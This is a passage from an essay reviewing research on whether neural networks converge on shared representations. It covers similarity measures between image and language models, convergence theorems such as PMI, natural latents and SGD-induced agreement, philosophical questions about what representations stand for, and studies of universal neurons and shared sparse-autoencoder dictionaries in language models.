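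To find out, they needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is like the shortest road network connecting a set of towns. With $n$ towns, each tree has $n-1$ roads, and the score is the share of roads that the two models' trees have in common, regardless of length.

They used the same 204 pairs of models as Gröger and colleagues and calibrated the scores in the same way. The two models in every pair shared more of their trees than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues then added distances by giving each shared neighbour or road a weight

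$$w = e^{-|\log D_A - \log D_B|/\tau}$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and $\tau$ controls how strict the comparison is. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau = 1$, 0.39 for $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau = 0.01$.

| $\tau$ | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
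| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a stricter test can only reduce them. The advantage of larger models also shrank, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. They call this "structure over geometry".

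The evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks, because every minimum spanning tree contains the road from each town to its nearest neighbour. If it left one out, we could shorten the tree by building that road and closing a longer one out of the same town. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the roads that image and language models share are of this kind, so the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with $k = 1$. The models also shared more of the remaining roads than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that larger models shared more of them.

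### Stronger and weaker criteria

Shi and colleagues tried to settle the whole dispute in a paper published in October 2026. They treat each measure as a criterion that two models can pass or fail, and call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. If all the distances are exactly the same in two models, so is their order from shortest to longest. If the order is the same, so are the neighbours and the spanning tree. The reverse doesn't hold. If three pictures lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from one another in one model, and the corresponding distances in another are 2, 2.2 and 2.3, the neighbours and the tree are the same but the distances aren't.

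Agreement on neighbours doesn't guarantee agreement on trees, or vice versa, so the criteria can't all be ranked from weak to strong. They form a lattice, in which two criteria that can't be ranked against each other still share a stronger criterion that implies both and a weaker one that both imply. Huh and colleagues' claim about reality requires agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion, but their main evidence is agreement on neighbours, one of the weakest. On this view the studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because two models can pass one test and fail another.

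Shi and colleagues also doubt that calibration showed what Gröger and colleagues thought it did. The chance level of CKA for a pair of layers is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ measure how many dimensions each layer effectively uses. If they are 50 and 200, the chance level for 1,024 pairs is 100/1,023, or about 0.1. It differs from layer to layer, and the threshold for the best pair of layers follows the highest chance level among them. If this rises quickly with model size, calibration can turn an increase into a decrease. For example, suppose CKA rises from 0.4 in a small model to 0.5 in a large one while the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.29.

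Something similar happened in three of the four families of language models tested. The table shows how strongly CKA correlated with model size.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Shi and colleagues had also predicted a drop for Pythia but didn't find one because, they say, its CKA rose faster than the threshold. The direction of the calibrated trend stayed the same in all four families when they fixed the layers in advance instead of choosing the best pair. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems fair, but the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

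Their criticism of Koepke and colleagues is milder. Keeping $k$ at ten while adding pictures makes the test finer, so part of the fall in scores comes from the change of scale. When they repeated the experiment with between 256 and 16,384 pictures, the typical score for image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When $k$ grew with the collection, the scores stayed almost the same. Koepke and colleagues had already reported this pattern and described it as a matter of scale. Their argument relies on the finding that two image models still agree at the finer scale, and the change of scale doesn't explain why an image model and a language model don't.

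Shi and colleagues also found that image and language models differ in which things they place closer together. They tested a possible defence of the Platonic hypothesis, that the models put all distances in the same order and only stretch them differently, as in the example with three pictures. Allowing for any such stretching explained only about 0.1% more of the difference between the models than a simple change of scale and offset did.

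A smaller finding by Shi and colleagues could matter more than any of this. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the BLOOMZ family, using layers halfway through each model, the trend with model size changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. The rise in mKNN was the one result that had survived every earlier correction. If that rise depends on how researchers treat a few extreme activations, the shared-method explanation applies to the trend itself, although it doesn't explain why the scores are above chance.

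### Translating between text models without examples

The evidence for a shared arrangement is much stronger when both models process text. Text-embedding models turn documents into lists of numbers so they can be searched, and each model produces different numbers for the same document. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's numbers into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both.

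This is like matching two maps of the same country that have no place names. Unless the towns form a regular pattern such as a grid, the maps fit together in only one way, so the towns' positions are enough to identify them. The method, called vec2vec, trains networks to convert each model's output into a common space. The networks are also trained so that translating a text's numbers into the other model's space and back should return the original numbers.

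In one test, the researchers ranked 8,192 candidate texts by how close they were to a translated text. The correct text came first 99% of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. Without translation, its average rank was 4,169, about what guessing would give. Another standard method for matching two sets of points produced translations with an average similarity of 0.70 to the correct answer but almost never ranked the correct text first. General resemblance is evidently much easier to achieve than matching individual items.

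In *mini-vec2vec* (2025), Guy Dar proposed a version that uses only linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it. A simpler translation can only work if the original arrangements are more alike.

This result makes it hard to attribute the similarity between text models to the choice of a convenient score. But we still can't tell whether the similarity comes from the world or from writing, because the training and test texts came from the same collection and the models learned from text that people wrote. Researchers have also matched images with text without using known pairs, but Koepke and colleagues point out that the settings were small and restricted and that the methods don't scale to realistic collections.

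### What is a representation about?

Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show what their representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who sees the horse isn't mistaken. But we would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the person is wrong about the horse. The pattern of light reaching the eye also causes the state, so it isn't clear why the state should represent the dog and not the light.

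Measures such as mKNN and CKA don't help with this problem, because they only compare how two models arrange their inputs. Among the Wikipedia pairs, a group of nearby points might stand for wolves, photographs of wolves or things that people call wolves. These occur together so reliably that the scores would be the same in each case. Two models could also both confuse wolves with huskies, which would raise their agreement.

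One influential reply to Fodor is that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. The state represents dogs because it evolved to help animals deal with dogs, and a horse in poor light triggers it only by accident. Networks didn't evolve, but according to Nicholas Shea, learning can also give a state a function if the system keeps the state because it contributes to success. On this view, we would have to look at how the rest of the network uses a representation, as Landau and Keren recommend. This resembles Freiesleben's requirement that removing a feature disrupt what the network does with the concept.

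Shea's account works fairly well for an image network that learns to answer "wolf" correctly. Its implications are less clear for a language model, which is trained to predict words. The function of the model's "wolf" feature might be to track the animal or just how people write about it.

Huh and colleagues could answer that they need less than this, since a model can match the statistics of events even if philosophers disagree about what each part of it represents. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can be read this modestly, but then it doesn't establish that the models are recovering the structure of reality. The success of vec2vec suggests another reply, that a sufficiently detailed arrangement might leave only one plausible way to match its points to things. So far, though, researchers have used this to match one model with another, and settling what the points represent would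 require matching them to the world.

### Which kinds could the agreement support?

The least disputed result is that image and text models agree on broad groupings. In an ImageNet experiment, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions in which each model's representations varied. It fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. Three directions can separate a few large groups, such as animals, vehicles and food, but can't separate hundreds of species well.

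Some of these groups are good candidates for kinds. Animals share an ancestry and a great many properties that don't appear in captions or photographs, so "animal" passes Mill's test easily. "Vehicle" is at best a functional kind, like "camera eye". "Food" depends largely on what people can eat and choose to eat. All three groups would help a model arrange Wikipedia pictures, and we can't tell them apart by the scores.

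The collapse of the score is good evidence against a single shared representation, but weak evidence against the shared kinds that the realist defends. Both models could group wolves with wolves even if one matched them by pose and the other by the country in the caption. In a collection of 15 million pictures, a wolf's ten nearest neighbours may all be wolves in both models, even if the two models pick different ones. Researchers could test for kinds more directly by checking how many of a picture's neighbours belong to the same species in each model. Mayr's comparison in New Guinea was similar, because he counted species rather than individual birds.

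It would still matter who described the animals, because Wikipedia's editors chose pictures to illustrate their articles and wrote captions for human readers. An editor who writes "a grey wolf in the snow" has already divided the picture into an animal and its surroundings, and the language model starts from that division. DINOv2 learned without captions, so its agreement with language models shows that some of our categories correspond to patterns in photographs and aren't just verbal habits. But people also took and selected those photographs. CLIP's higher scores suggest that learning from human descriptions brings an image model closer to language models.

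Koepke and colleagues mention that writing out the value of every pixel converts a picture into text without losing any information. Such a text would contain much more than any caption, but there is little reason to expect a language model to place two of these lists close together because both pictures show wolves.

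## Mathematical arguments that learners must converge

Several researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, separate learners must end up with the same representation or with concepts that translate into one another. A proof could establish whether very different learners would also agree, which we can't learn from measurements on existing models. The assumptions determine whether this agreement comes from the world, the data or the way the networks learn.

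### Learning what occurs together

Huh and colleagues imagine a world that is a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. They assume that both records are lossless, so different events always give different records.

Their learner is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell two sorts of pairs apart. Some pairs of records come from events close together in time, and others are random. The learner gives each record a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors to judge which sort of pair they are. If both sorts are equally common, the correct odds that records $a$ and $b$ come from nearby events are $P(a,b)/P(a)P(b)$, where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of finding them together. The logarithm of these odds is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

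$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The PMI is positive if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if less often. Training brings the inner products of a learner's vectors close to the PMI plus a constant. A lossless record only renames the events, which doesn't change how often they occur together. The PMI is therefore the same for pictures and sentences, and each learner ends up with the same distances between its vectors.

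Take a world with four equally common events: a wolf, a forest, a husky and a street.

| Nearby events | Probability of each ordered pair | Probability by chance | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same event twice | 4/32 | 2/32 | 1 |
| Wolf and forest, or husky and street | 2/32 | 2/32 | 0 |
| Any other two events | 1/32 | 2/32 | −1 |

The squared distance between two vectors is $\text{PMI}(a,a)+\text{PMI}(b,b)-2\,\text{PMI}(a,b)$. The wolf is therefore at a squared distance of 2 from the forest and 4 from both the husky and the street. (Some tables of PMI values can't be inner products at all, so Huh and colleagues also assume that the world is "smooth enough". This one is.)

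Now suppose the writer uses the word "dog" for both the wolf and the husky. "Dog" makes up half of all sentences and occurs with "forest" with probability 3/32, where chance would give 4/32, so their PMI is −0.42. The PMI of "dog" and "street" is the same. The picture learner still places the wolf nearer to the forest than to the street, but the text learner places "dog" equally far from both. The text learner also gives the wolf and the husky the same vector, although they are as far apart as any two events in the pictures. With $k = 1$ and ties broken at random, the mutual nearest-neighbour score falls from 1 to 0.25, below the chance baseline of 1/3.

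Huh and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that when records lose information, agreement between learners will rise only as far as the information shared by the records allows.

The argument also assumes that events occur together equally often in both learners' data. If one collection of photographs came from a city with a zoo, wolves would appear near streets more often, and the PMI of wolves and streets would change even if each photograph were lossless. The learners' agreement therefore comes from their data, and it reflects the world only if things occur together in the data as they do in the world.

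### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

For networks in general, Huh and colleagues have no such derivation. They propose three pressures towards agreement instead.

Training networks on more tasks could make them converge, because fewer representations work for all of the tasks. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can ignore the difference between wolves and huskies, but one that must also name the species and judge the pose can't. Greater capacity could also make networks converge, because if there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to produce it than a small one.

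Greater capacity alone could reduce agreement between networks rather than increase it, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add to their argument a bias toward simple solutions, which they think is stronger in larger networks and leads those networks to similar solutions.

These hypotheses are reasonable, but only the first, about tasks, has much to do with what the network learns about, and people choose the tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one narrow purpose might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Capacity and simplicity are properties of the learner. What counts as simple also depends on the architecture and training procedure, so two very different designs could arrive at different simplest solutions.

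### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them using different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latents determine hers, even if she doesn't know what his are. They don't assume that either agent is a particular kind of learner.

Suppose that someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is its probability of landing heads. It meets two conditions, at least approximately:

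- *Mediation* means that once we know the latent, one batch tells us nothing more about the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach required the same of a common cause, such as the bad mushrooms in Salmon's example. If we know that the bias is 0.7, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second.
- *Redundancy* means that either batch alone is enough to work out the latent. With a bias of 0.7, each batch will contain about 700 heads, typically give or take 14, so either gives a good estimate. With one flip in each batch, this condition would fail.

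Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is another example. We can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one portion give us almost no information about those in a distant one.

A latent can meet one condition without the other. The majority, heads or tails, is redundant because it will nearly always be the same in both batches. But it doesn't mediate, because a first batch with 900 heads leads us to expect more heads in the second than one with 600 does. The complete list of flips in the first batch does mediate, since knowing it leaves nothing more to learn about that batch, but it isn't redundant because we can't work it out from the second batch.

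Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates between two batches of flips determines any latent that is redundant across them. The batches can share information only through the mediator, so the mediator must contain any information that both batches contain. Their calculation starts with every bias of the coin equally likely. The second batch then leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair flip. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about that majority.

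So if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that mediates will determine it. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the full list of flips from either batch as his latent, so the guarantee requires that each batch alone determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents share a concept. If Bob remembers only a list of coin flips, he has the information needed to work out the coin's bias, but he may never have thought of a coin as having one. The agents would also still have to find out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell note.

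A natural latent also doesn't always exist. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that the world generally meets the conditions for one to exist, at least approximately, so very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts. The theorem can't establish this, because it only describes what follows when the conditions hold. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect learners to use natural latents where they exist. A learner with limited memory benefits from keeping only what connects different observations, and a learner that sometimes lacks an observation benefits from relying on information it can also get from the others. They also cite Huh and colleagues' results as evidence that networks converge, but the later studies of image and text models have weakened that evidence.

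This argument comes closer to natural kinds than the others do. We could learn roughly what wolves are like from either of two large samples, and once we knew that, we could learn little more about the wolves in one sample by studying those in the other. The typical traits of wolves are therefore something like a natural latent, and they are also projectible. The species is a less suitable latent for two halves of one photograph, because a wolf's head and tail tend to have the same colour even after we know that it is a wolf.

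Here the convergence comes from structure in what the agents observe, regardless of how they learn. If their observations are representative, that structure exists in the world. But if every photograph of a wolf in both samples includes snow, snow will seem to be a typical trait of wolves.

### Agreement that training produces

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove a stronger result for a simpler kind of network. Their networks are linear, meaning each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The two networks may differ in depth and width, and they may receive different versions of the same inputs, such as measurements in different units, as long as no information is lost. Both learn to predict the same noisy labels. Ziyin and Chuang conclude that every trainable layer of one network will have the same inner products as every trainable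 layer of the other, up to a constant factor.

This is surprising because infinitely many sets of weights give the lowest possible error, and nearly all of them lack this agreement. The training procedure selects among them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each adjustment from a few random examples and then takes a step of limited size. Its effect is approximately to minimise

$$\text{error} + \eta \times \text{average squared gradient}$$

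where $\eta$ is the step size. Among solutions with the same error, it therefore favours those where individual noisy examples push the weights around least.

For example, suppose that a network has to reproduce the height and length of animals, which vary independently and by the same amount. One hidden neuron carries the height with strength $q_1$ and another carries the length with strength $q_2$. The output layer divides by the same strengths to recover the original values. The second term above is then proportional to

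$$a\left(\frac{1}{q_1^2}+\frac{1}{q_2^2}\right) + b\,(q_1^2+q_2^2)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. It is smallest when $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equal. Now give a second network the length in units a quarter of the size, so that the numbers are four times as large. This changes $a$, but $q_1$ and $q_2$ still come out equal, so both networks arrange the animals in the same way.

Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, would disrupt this agreement. The second network can carry the length at strength $q_2$ with a weight of only $q_2/4$, so weight decay penalises $1/q_2^2 + q_2^2/16$. This is smallest at $q_2 = 2$, while $q_1$ is 1. The second network would then stretch the length to twice its proper size relative to the height, and the two networks could disagree about which animals are most alike.

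Ziyin and Chuang list several other ways to break the agreement. For instance, the networks would retain traces of their different starting weights if the steps were infinitely small. Transforming one network's labels would also break the agreement.

The agreement comes from the learner and doesn't depend on any of Huh and colleagues' three pressures. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is a simpler function than the others. The target could be arbitrary, such as the sum of an object's greenness and roundness, and the two networks would still agree perfectly.

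It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary networks, which aren't linear. The theorem first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), and Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments with deep linear networks have confirmed it. But their proof concerns the solutions that minimise the expression above, and doesn't show that SGD always reaches one.

### The same answers from different representations

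Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain that a network's outputs don't determine its hidden representation, so something else has to select one. A two-layer linear network computes $W_2W_1x$ for an input $x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The outputs stay the same because $Q^{-1}$ and $Q$ cancel, but the hidden representation changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$.

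Network B in the earlier wolf and husky example differs from network A in just this way. It halves the animal activation and doubles the background activation. If its next layer reverses both changes, the two networks will produce the same output for every picture, even though their mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is zero.

Braun and colleagues also built a linear network whose outputs were correct but whose hidden activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant. They then trained an ordinary nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on any of the training set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a faithful explanation of a network to match its internal activations as well as its answers, so an explanation that was faithful to the original digit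 network would not be faithful to the altered one.

Requiring a linear network to do well on new data doesn't rule out such representations, and neither does requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs. Both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Noise in the weights is different, because it increases the average error by an amount that depends on

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

where $X$ contains all the inputs. The networks that tolerate this noise best therefore have small hidden activations and small output weights. Braun and colleagues prove that all such networks have the same inner products between inputs. In nonlinear networks they had no such proof, but simulations showed a similar pattern. Adding useless neurons left the answers unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights.

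Penalising large weights also determines the inner products if the networks receive the same inputs in the same form. This is consistent with Ziyin and Chuang's result, in which weight decay disrupted the agreement only because the inputs differed.

The connections in a brain are noisy too, so brains and artificial networks may resemble one another partly because both have to tolerate noise. Macaques didn't learn from ImageNet, but their brains may still share this bias with artificial networks, which affects how we should interpret comparisons between the two.

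Braun and colleagues' result is a serious problem for the idea that many tasks alone lead to one representation, because tasks constrain a network's answers, and different hidden representations can produce the same answers. The result doesn't affect the PMI result. A contrastive learner calculates its answers from inner products, so the correct answers fix the inner products, though only in its last layer. It doesn't affect the theorem about natural latents either, because that theorem concerns what information a latent contains, not how a network arranges it.

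Braun and colleagues show what is possible, not what training usually produces. Nobody has reported a network that learned to draw elephants by accident.

### What counts as the same representation

Whether two networks have the same representation depends on which differences we ignore. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about sameness is incomplete until we say which transformations we permit.

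| Permitted transformations | What they preserve | Where this standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | All distances | The PMI result |
| These and uniform scaling | Angles and the order of distances | mKNN, CKA, Ziyin and Chuang's theorem |
| Shifts and any invertible linear transformation | Straight lines and the number of dimensions | Whether a weighted sum can recover a property |
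| Any invertible function | Which inputs have different representations | Natural latents |

Networks A and B are the same by the third standard but different by the second, so the natural abstraction hypothesis could be true even if CKA and mKNN scores stayed low.

The strictest standard is too demanding for most comparisons, since models with different designs and tasks rarely have exactly the same distances. More permissive ones can make agreement trivial on small samples. Suppose that network A represents a wolf as (1, 0) and a lorry as (0, 1), while network B represents them as (3, 1) and (1, 2). The linear transformation

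$$(x, y) \mapsto (3x + y,\; x + 2y)$$

turns A's vectors into B's. We could have found one for almost any two vectors in B, so the match means nothing. A third picture provides a real test. If A represents a bus as (1, 1), B must represent it as (4, 3), and it may not.

Yao and colleagues cite a general version of this point, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues made in 2019. If both layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others', a measure that permits every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish the layers. For two layers with 4,096 neurons each, even a thousand pictures would be too few to distinguish them. The most permissive standard in the table distinguishes even less, because any two networks that give every picture its own vector would count as the same. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem because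 redundancy limits what a natural latent can contain.

A network's design sometimes determines which standard we must use. The attention layers of a language model compare vectors called queries and keys using inner products. We can transform all the keys and undo the effect in the queries without changing the model's answers. Distances between keys are therefore a property of a particular set of weights, not of the function that the model computes. Yao and colleagues accept that these distances are real, since training produces a particular set of weights, but they say that researchers would have to show that the distances are stable across seeds before drawing wider conclusions.

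### Separating the sources of agreement

The world, the data and the learner can all affect the same representation. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model that separates some of their effects:

$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,m_i(x)\,v_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is 1 if the object $x$ has attribute $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Every network has the same $z_i$, but each has its own direction $v_i$ for the attribute and its own strength $m_i$. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, objects that share enough attributes will be close together in every network, but the exact distances can differ. This would explain why image and text models agree better on neighbours than on distances.

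Some of their experiments support the model. Subtracting each network's average activations and rescaling the results consistently increased agreement, so part of the disagreement came from the learners. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare words. The pattern suggested that noise falls with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. Some disagreement may therefore disappear with more data.

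But Bangachev and colleagues assume that the attributes are the same for every network, and their experiments can't show whether those attributes come from the world or from what people write about it. For example, two models trained on enough stories could both learn that a unicorn has four legs and a horn.

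## Dictionary features in language models

Bangachev and colleagues assume in their model that networks share a list of attributes, but they don't specify the attributes. To identify those in language models, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary. When similar entries turn up in several models, the models may have learned the same features, or the autoencoders may have broken down different activations in the same way. The second explanation is unusually easy to test because researchers can rerun the method on an unchanged model.

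### Neurons that recur across seeds

Comparing single neurons requires no dictionary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The copies differed only in their seeds. The researchers ran all five on 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and, like Li and colleagues, looked for each neuron's best-correlated partner in the other copies.

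Any two layers that process the same text will be somewhat similar, so the researchers repeated the search among random mixtures of the other copy's neurons, which carry much the same information but have no functions of their own. They called a neuron universal if its best match among real neurons beat its best match among mixtures by more than 0.5 on average. They admit that this threshold is arbitrary.

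In a medium-sized GPT-2, about 1.3% of neurons passed (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.2% in a small one. This difference fits Dravid and colleagues' finding that the share of matched neurons falls as models grow, but size may not explain it, because Pythia-160M is about as large as the small GPT-2 and only 1.3% of its neurons passed.

The universal neurons usually have a clear function. Many respond to one particular word. Eighteen of the 26 letters each have a neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to plurals, to places in Canada, to certain positions in the text, or to a comma in the previous token. Some are easier to describe by their effects. One raises the probability of a year between 1700 and 2050, and a few change how confident the model's prediction is but hardly affect which word is most likely.

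*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) also reports that these neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse, so as a group they meet Freiesleben's condition that a representation must affect what the network does.

Few of these features look like candidates for natural kinds, though. "Comes after a comma" describes a position in a document, and words that begin with K have little else in common, as Mill found with plants that have five stamens. These features recur because every copy of GPT-2 is trained to predict English text.

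### The best of many matches

If models spread most features across neurons, the other 99% of neurons may still encode many shared features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) looked for these by comparing dictionaries from pairs of related models, such as two sizes of Pythia and several versions of Google's Gemma. Both models in a pair split text into the same tokens, so the researchers could compare how strongly each dictionary entry responded to each token. They matched every entry with the one in the other dictionary whose responses correlated most strongly with its own.

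A search like this can produce good matches by luck. Suppose we run two models on 100 short texts, and an entry in the first dictionary is active on five of them. Each entry in the second dictionary is active on five texts chosen at random, so any overlap is due to chance. Two entries that share three of their five texts have a correlation of 0.58, which rises to 0.79 if they share four.

| Entries to choose from | Chance that at least one shares three or more texts | Chance that at least one shares four or more |
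|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 32,768 | Over 99.99% | 19% |

A correlation of 0.58 would be striking for a pair picked in advance, but as the best result among 32,768 candidates, it is not by itself evidence of a real match. Shuffling the texts for one model, as Gröger and colleagues shuffled captions, would show how high a correlation chance alone can produce.

More text also helps, but less so for rare features. For the Gemma models, Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens and dictionaries of 16,384 entries. If an entry is active on only three of those tokens, and the candidates are equally rare, an unrelated candidate will almost certainly be active on one of the same three, which gives the pair a correlation of about 0.33.

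Lan and colleagues discarded feature pairs with correlations below 0.1, pairs that mainly responded to punctuation or blank space, and pairs whose two features had no word in common among their five strongest tokens. They also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

For the surviving pairs, they then tested whether the two models arrange the entries' directions similarly. Their main measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), discards the minor dimensions of each space, finds the linear combinations of the remaining ones on which the paired entries agree best, and averages the resulting correlations. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same entries were paired at random. As with image and text models, agreement was weaker on a stricter measure that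 compares the distances between entries, which gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

Chance matches can't explain the 0.70, because the researchers paired entries by when they were active and tested the pairs by comparing their directions. The filters are a more serious worry. Pairs that passed them share a word, and randomly paired entries usually don't, so the random control also removes any rough agreement about topics. If the two models agreed only in separating words for emotions from words for months, the real pairs would still score higher than the random ones.

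Some tests within a single topic address this. For 24 pairs of emotion features in the Pythia models, the score was 0.83, and shuffling the partners among those 24 lowered it to 0.15. For 21 pairs of country features in two Gemma models, the score was 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, but that difference could be due to chance.

Lan and colleagues' evidence therefore supports the limited claim that some groups of features have similar arrangements in related models. The 0.70 leaves out about four-fifths of the pairs, so it doesn't measure how much the models have in common. The researchers also report that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. They may have been right to remove them, but the scores depend partly on that choice.

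### One dictionary for several models

Matching dictionaries after training can fail just because each autoencoder divided the same information differently. To avoid this, some researchers train a single dictionary for several models at once. In 2025, Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders, which take this approach with vision models. At each training step, the autoencoder converts one randomly chosen model's activations into strengths for the shared dictionary entries, then uses those strengths to reconstruct every model's activations.

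In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of 32,768 entries for four language models from different companies and institutes. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a shared entry has the same number in every model but a separate direction in each. For each stretch of text, the models jointly determine which 128 entries to use, though half of the time a single model determines them for all four. Each model's strengths for those entries must then suffice to rebuild its own activations and those of the other three.

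The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did. When entries were selected separately for each model, a typical entry's strengths correlated at 0.79 across models. The best matches between separately trained dictionaries typically reached only 0.45.

The shared dictionary's training rewards agreement, so its results don't show that it found features which separate dictionaries had missed. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three tests of sharing. In an earlier version of the experiment, they stopped requiring each model to rebuild the others' activations. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while each model's ability to rebuild its own activations hardly changed. The higher correlation therefore came from the extra requirement. Fit to the models' own activations can't show which dictionary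 is right, because both describe them about equally well.

The results also depend heavily on how one trains the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues wrote their own version of the universal sparse autoencoder and trained it on the same four models. It explained 76% of the variation, compared with 80% for their design. But when each model was used alone, the typical entry in the autoencoder's dictionary had a correlation of zero across models. Someone using only that method might have concluded that the four models share very little.

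Still, no training objective can make models share information that they don't have. One model's feature strengths explained about 75% of the variation in another model's activations. Even a simple linear map between two models, without a dictionary, explained 61% on average. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder to connect it to Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company that had not been used to build the dictionary. The result described Hunyuan's activations as well as Hunyuan's own dictionary did.

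A shared dictionary finds information that the models have in common, but the dictionary itself largely determines how that information is divided into entries. Whether the entries track natural kinds depends on that division. For example, four models might all contain the information needed to tell wolves from huskies, and a shared dictionary could still put wolves and snow in the same entry.

Even when models share entries, "the computation each model performs with them stays partly model-specific," according to Ognev and colleagues. They scored how well each entry reflects the input and how strongly it affects the output, and these scores correlated at only about 0.5 between models.

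### Changing only the tool's seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. If the language model contained one correct list of features and the autoencoders could recover it, their dictionaries should have been the same apart from the order of the entries.

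The researchers paired the entries one to one, as Mahner and colleagues later paired their dimensions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They did the pairing twice, first with the directions that the encoder uses to detect features and then with those that the decoder uses to rebuild them. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

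Dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared only 30%.

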